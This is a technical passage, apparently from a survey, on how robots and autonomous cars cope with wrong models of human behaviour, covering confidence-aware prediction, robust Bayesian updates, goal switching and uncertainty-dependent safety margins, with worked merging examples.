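A robot can also respond to poor predictions gradually, without waiting for an alarm. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats the rationality coefficient β as a measure of confidence in the model instead of a trait of the person. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of β. When someone does something the model gave a low probability, the belief shifts towards low values, the forecast of where the person will go spreads out, and the robot keeps further away. Between observations the belief evens out slightly, so that old evidence loses weight.

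In the merging example, suppose β is equally likely to be 0.25 or 4, and a driver brakes after one nudge but not after the next. A robot that assumed β = 4 would put the probability that the driver is attentive at 0.02. A robot that infers β and the driver's type together would put that probability at 0.47, and the probability that β = 0.25 at 0.96. It would conclude that its model fits this driver badly and remain uncertain whether the driver is attentive.

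Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people on 48 walks and simulated a small drone flying past the recorded walkers. When people walked round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that inferred β generally kept further away than drones with a fixed high or low β, and also arrived sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the drone's list, it kept a similar distance to the other two and arrived several seconds sooner. All three did about equally well when the model was correct. The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't. Before a planner could use the method for probing, the person's modelled reward would have to include the robot.

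With a low β, the planner assigns almost no value to a nudge, so lowering β also tends to stop the robot from probing. A wide forecast can also still be too optimistic. If the model predicts that a driver will brake with probability 0.9, but the driver insists on going first and brakes with probability 0.1, lowering β to 0 moves the prediction only to 0.5.

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the robot uses its forecast to decide which human actions to guard against. It infers β, its confidence in the human model, together with the person's role as leader or follower. It discards trajectories with a predicted probability of 0.001 or less and uses the most extreme steering and acceleration in the rest as limits on the person's controls. It then computes the unsafe set, the states from which it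 could not avoid a collision if the person used the worst controls within those limits. A safety controller takes over at the edge of this set. If the person fits neither role, the belief settles on a low β, the robot keeps almost every trajectory, and the unsafe set grows back towards its full worst-case size.

The table shows how often the safety controller intervened when it used the full unsafe set and when it used the adaptive one. Each entry is an average over 20 simulated encounters.

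| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, adaptive set | Highway, full set | Highway, adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

None of these 20 encounters ended in a collision, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 14%. A version that inferred the role but not β collided in 25% of its roundabout encounters with drivers who ignored it, because it kept using a model that didn't apply to them.

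### Adding an "other" hypothesis

Another way to allow for unexpected people is to add an "other" type with a vague response model. Suppose the merging car starts with probabilities of 0.45 for attentive, 0.45 for distracted and 0.10 for other, and its response model has drivers of type "other" braking after half of all nudges. If a driver brakes after 5 of 10 nudges, the probability of "other" rises to 0.66. Without the extra type, the probability of "distracted" would have been 0.95.

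Including an "other" driver type makes the car slower to decide about ordinary drivers. After the driver brakes once, the car's belief that the driver is attentive is 0.74 instead of 0.82. If the car assumes that merging in front of an "other" driver is as bad as merging in front of a distracted one, it needs a belief of 0.75 to merge, so a single nudge is no longer enough.

A run of ordinary reactions can also drive the probability of "other" so low that the robot is slow to recover when something odd happens. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) studies a similar problem with a pedestrian who may be hidden from view. A simulated car sped up and hit the pedestrian after its belief that they were there faded to zero. With a reset rule that kept the belief from fading, the car slowed down and passed safely. A minimum probability for "other" would have the same effect, but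 the robot could then never become fully confident about anyone.

### Weaker updates and more robust probes

If the model may be wrong, the robot can also give each reaction less weight. A tempered update raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)^α

With α = 0.5, the belief in "attentive" goes from 0.5 to 0.68 after a brake and to 0.26 otherwise, instead of 0.82 and 0.11. If attentive drivers really brake half the time, the nudge gains 0.04 bits on average instead of losing 0.18. The robot also no longer merges after a single brake, which avoids the average loss of 0.5 points. But if the original model was right, the average information gain drops from 0.40 bits to 0.31, and the value of a single nudge from 1.5 to 0.

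Abdulsamad and colleagues derive this update from a worst-case argument. An imaginary opponent may change the joint distribution of hidden states and reactions, within a limit on its average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model. The designer chooses probes that still give the most information after the opponent's change. For a fixed α, the resulting score is

I_α(u_R) = α/(α − 1) · log₂ Σ_{u_H} [ Σ_θ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)^α ]^{1/α}

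The score becomes ordinary information gain as α approaches 1, and for α near 1 it is roughly that gain minus a penalty for how much the gain varies from case to case. As α approaches 0, the opponent can remove all the information.

Suppose the car can nudge, switch on its indicator or flash its headlights. Attentive drivers make room for the indicator 80% of the time, and distracted drivers do so 20% of the time. After a flash, 40% of attentive drivers flash back and no distracted driver does.

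| Probe | Ordinary information gain (bits) | Robust score at α = 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Indicator | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Headlights | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The headlights overtake the indicator because the model gives zero probability to a distracted driver flashing back, and no limit on the divergence allows the opponent to raise that probability above zero. The robust score therefore assumes that the model's zeros are correct. It also leaves the nudge in first place, even if the nudge is the one probe the model has wrong, because the opponent's changes allow for error in the model generally and are not based on information about where it fails.

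Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments on each of two statistical problems, using data noisier than the model assumed. Robust designs and updates cut the estimation error by about a third on one problem and by 4% on the other. The researchers warn that the method can be too cautious, and they leave open how to adjust α as data come in.

When a planner scores probes by random sampling, it can overvalue the one that looks best. One remedy is to choose probes at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top score. In one set of tests, this reduced the average shortfall relative to the best design from 0.28 to 0.02. A car would have to restrict the random choice to probes it had already found safe.

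*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* replaces the likelihood with a loss ℓ, which measures how badly each hypothesis fits the reaction, and a learning rate ω:

b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) · exp(−ω · ℓ_θ(u_H))

Using the negative log-likelihood as the loss gives the tempered update again, with ω in place of α. Other losses discount outliers. The paper's measure for choosing a probe, the Gibbs expected information gain, uses the same loss to decide how much each possible reaction should count:

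G(u_R) = Σ_{u_H} w(u_H) · D_KL(b_new ‖ b), where w(u_H) ∝ Σ_θ b(θ) · exp(−ω · ℓ_θ(u_H))

The weights w add up to 1. With the negative log-likelihood and ω = 0.5, the nudge scores 0.13 bits.

In four simulated design problems, this approach tended to predict better than standard design when the model was wrong, especially when outliers contaminated the data. In a drug-concentration problem, it predicted worse than standard design when the model was right, because it learned more slowly. Tempering alone was less dependable. In the drug-concentration problem, with the wrong model and ω = 0.2, its predictions got worse as it collected more data.

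Neither paper tested its method on people. Discounting outliers is also risky around drivers, because a driver who unexpectedly speeds up after a nudge provides the evidence the robot most needs.

### Goals that switch

A model of a person can become wrong during an interaction because the person changes their mind. *I've Changed My Mind* uses a strict surprise test to detect this in a shared kitchen. The robot keeps up to three candidate lists of the cook's past actions that might still matter, and adds each new action to all of them. If none of the lists fits any stored way of making a recipe, the robot concludes that the cook's goal has changed. It then rebuilds the lists, dropping the most specialised past actions first, since fetching a common ingredient is more likely to be useful for the new dish.

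The simulations covered all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. The robot settled on the new goal sooner and wasted fewer steps than one using a Bayesian filter that allowed for random goal changes. This held even when the simulated cook made a mistake at 10% of steps. However, each cook switched only once, and the robot needed 2 to 5 seconds per decision. The robot also needs a complete list of goals. If someone starts a dish that isn't on the list, the robot will treat it as a switch to one that is.

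Recovering from a misread intention matters for comfort as well as speed. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a user study in which participants reported less physical stress with a robot that could correct its mistakes than with a version that couldn't. One participant said the version without correction approached them when they had not meant to cooperate.

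### People who adapt to the robot

Changes between encounters are harder to notice, because each encounter may look normal on its own. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues) tested a leader-follower planner with a fixed model of the driver. Each participant met it 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants chose to yield significantly less often by the end, except at the roundabout, where they already rarely yielded at the start. Ten people in a driving simulator made significantly more progress in all three settings, although they had practised to an expert level beforehand. The planner was designed to slow people down, so they had more reason to resist it than they would a car programmed only to merge.

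Sagheb and colleagues propose a model with two layers of change. The first layer updates the person's current strategy, such as defensive or aggressive driving, in response to the robot. The second gradually updates the rule that governs those responses, so that a driver who used to yield to a merging car may start to accelerate instead. The robot treats the strategy and the rule as hidden states and considers how its current action will affect both. In user studies with 11 and 20 people, each lasting more than 25 interactions, planners based on this idea maintained their influence over people better than existing methods did.

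A probing car's nudge can therefore make later nudges less informative. If attentive drivers' braking rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as they get used to the car, a nudge gives 0.19 bits of information instead of 0.40. A car can rarely detect whether it has encountered a driver before, so a fleet may have to track this change in braking across a whole town and include the lost information in the penalty for each nudge.

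### A safety margin that depends on the belief

All these remedies take time to work, and the car must avoid collisions in the meantime. The planner that Wang and colleagues developed ties its safety margin to clarity, the measure of certainty they also used to compare planners:

c = 1 / (1 + variance of θ)

Clarity is close to 0 when the robot knows little and approaches 1 as the variance shrinks. The planner predicts a distribution of safety distances and averages the worst 5%. That average should be at least

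h_safe + κ · (1/c − 1)

Since 1/c − 1 is the variance, κ sets how many extra metres each unit of variance requires. With h_safe = 1 metre and κ = 2, the car needs 3 metres at a clarity of 0.5 and 1.2 metres at 0.9. Low clarity also limits how quickly the car may use up any spare distance. The limit is soft, meaning the planner can violate it, but doing so adds a penalty to its objective.

Wang and colleagues' planner also pays a penalty of λ · (1 − c), averaged over the planning horizon, for remaining uncertain. This leads to a simple bound on the cost of probing:

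planned cost with probing − planned cost without it ≤ λ · (1 − c) + solver error

Apart from solver error, the planner accepts a higher-cost plan only if it reduces the uncertainty penalty by at least the added cost. The penalty cannot fall by more than its current size, so that size limits how much cost probing can add. If λ = 2, the limit is 1 unit at a clarity of 0.5 and 0.2 at 0.9. The planner calculates these costs from its own belief, so the limit still holds when the belief is wrong, but the real cost of the probe may be much higher.

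A second bound covers the total expected loss over T planning steps, compared with a controller that knows θ:

expected loss ≤ C₁ · A + C₂ · √(T · A) + total solver error

Here A is the expected sum of 1 − c over all the steps, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The loss depends on how far the robot's estimate θ̂ is from the truth, which the robot can't observe. The proof replaces that error with the variance of the belief, and for this it assumes that the variance is calibrated:

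E[ (θ̂ − θ)² ] ≤ variance of θ

A wrong response model can break this assumption without the planner detecting it. The planner uses a Kalman filter, whose variance depends on the robot's probes and hardly at all on the driver's reactions. Suppose the initial estimate of θ is 1 with a variance of 1, the model predicts that a nudge causes braking of 2θ m/s², and the noise has a variance of 1. The first nudge cuts the variance of the estimate to 0.2 and the second cuts it to 0.11, however the driver reacts.

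Suppose the driver brakes at 4 m/s² after the first nudge and speeds up at 2 m/s² after the second. The second reaction is more than four standard deviations from the prediction, but clarity still rises to 0.9 and the required margin shrinks from 3 metres to 1.2. If the estimate were off by 1, replacing the variance with the squared error would keep the margin at 3 metres.

A designer can check the model by dividing each squared prediction error by the variance the filter predicted for it. This ratio averages 1 for a calibrated filter, but it is about 17 for the driver's second reaction. The planner could respond to a high ratio by increasing the variance, which would restore the wider margin, but ordinary noise would then sometimes make the car cautious.

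### Limits that do not depend on the belief

The full unsafe set that Tian and colleagues used for comparison guards against anything the other car can physically do. It doesn't depend on beliefs about the driver, so a wrong response model can't relax it. But this protection led to frequent interventions, even with drivers who were willing to make room (left-hand column for each road).

A nudge may need a much simpler limit than a full merge. Suppose the car takes 2 seconds to drift out and return, and the driver alongside could accelerate at up to 3 m/s². That driver could gain up to ½ × 3 × 2² = 6 metres compared with holding a steady speed. If the car nudges only when it has at least 6 metres more room than it would need at steady speeds, it can be wrong about the driver's attention and still get back in time. This rule covers only the nudge, so the merge that follows needs its own limit.

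Naveed and colleagues apply the same principle to physical unknowns such as tyre friction. The stricter version of their method allows a probe only if it is safe for every value in a bounded set, however unlikely some values seem. The set shrinks only when measurements rule values out, and it always contains the true value as long as measurement errors stay within an assumed bound. Nobody can guarantee such a bound for human reactions, but if a driver's reactions ruled out every value in the set, that would be a clear sign that the model's assumptions were wrong.

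The remaining option is not to probe. When Wang and colleagues tested simplified versions of their planner, the version with a fixed margin and no probing had the lowest collision rate, at 0.5%. The rate was 2.1% with probing but no adaptive margin, and 0.9% with the full planner. The version that didn't probe took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 for the full planner, and completed fewer manoeuvres. The simulated drivers kept the same characteristics throughout, which suits a margin that relaxes as uncertainty about the driver falls.

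In the merging example, a nudge that lowers the score by 0.5 points yields a net gain of 1 point if the model is right and a net loss of 1 point if attentive drivers brake only half the time. Waiting is worth 0 in both cases. If these are the only two possibilities, the car should nudge only while the probability that its model is right is above 50%. A surprise alarm from the fleet could easily lower that probability below 50%.
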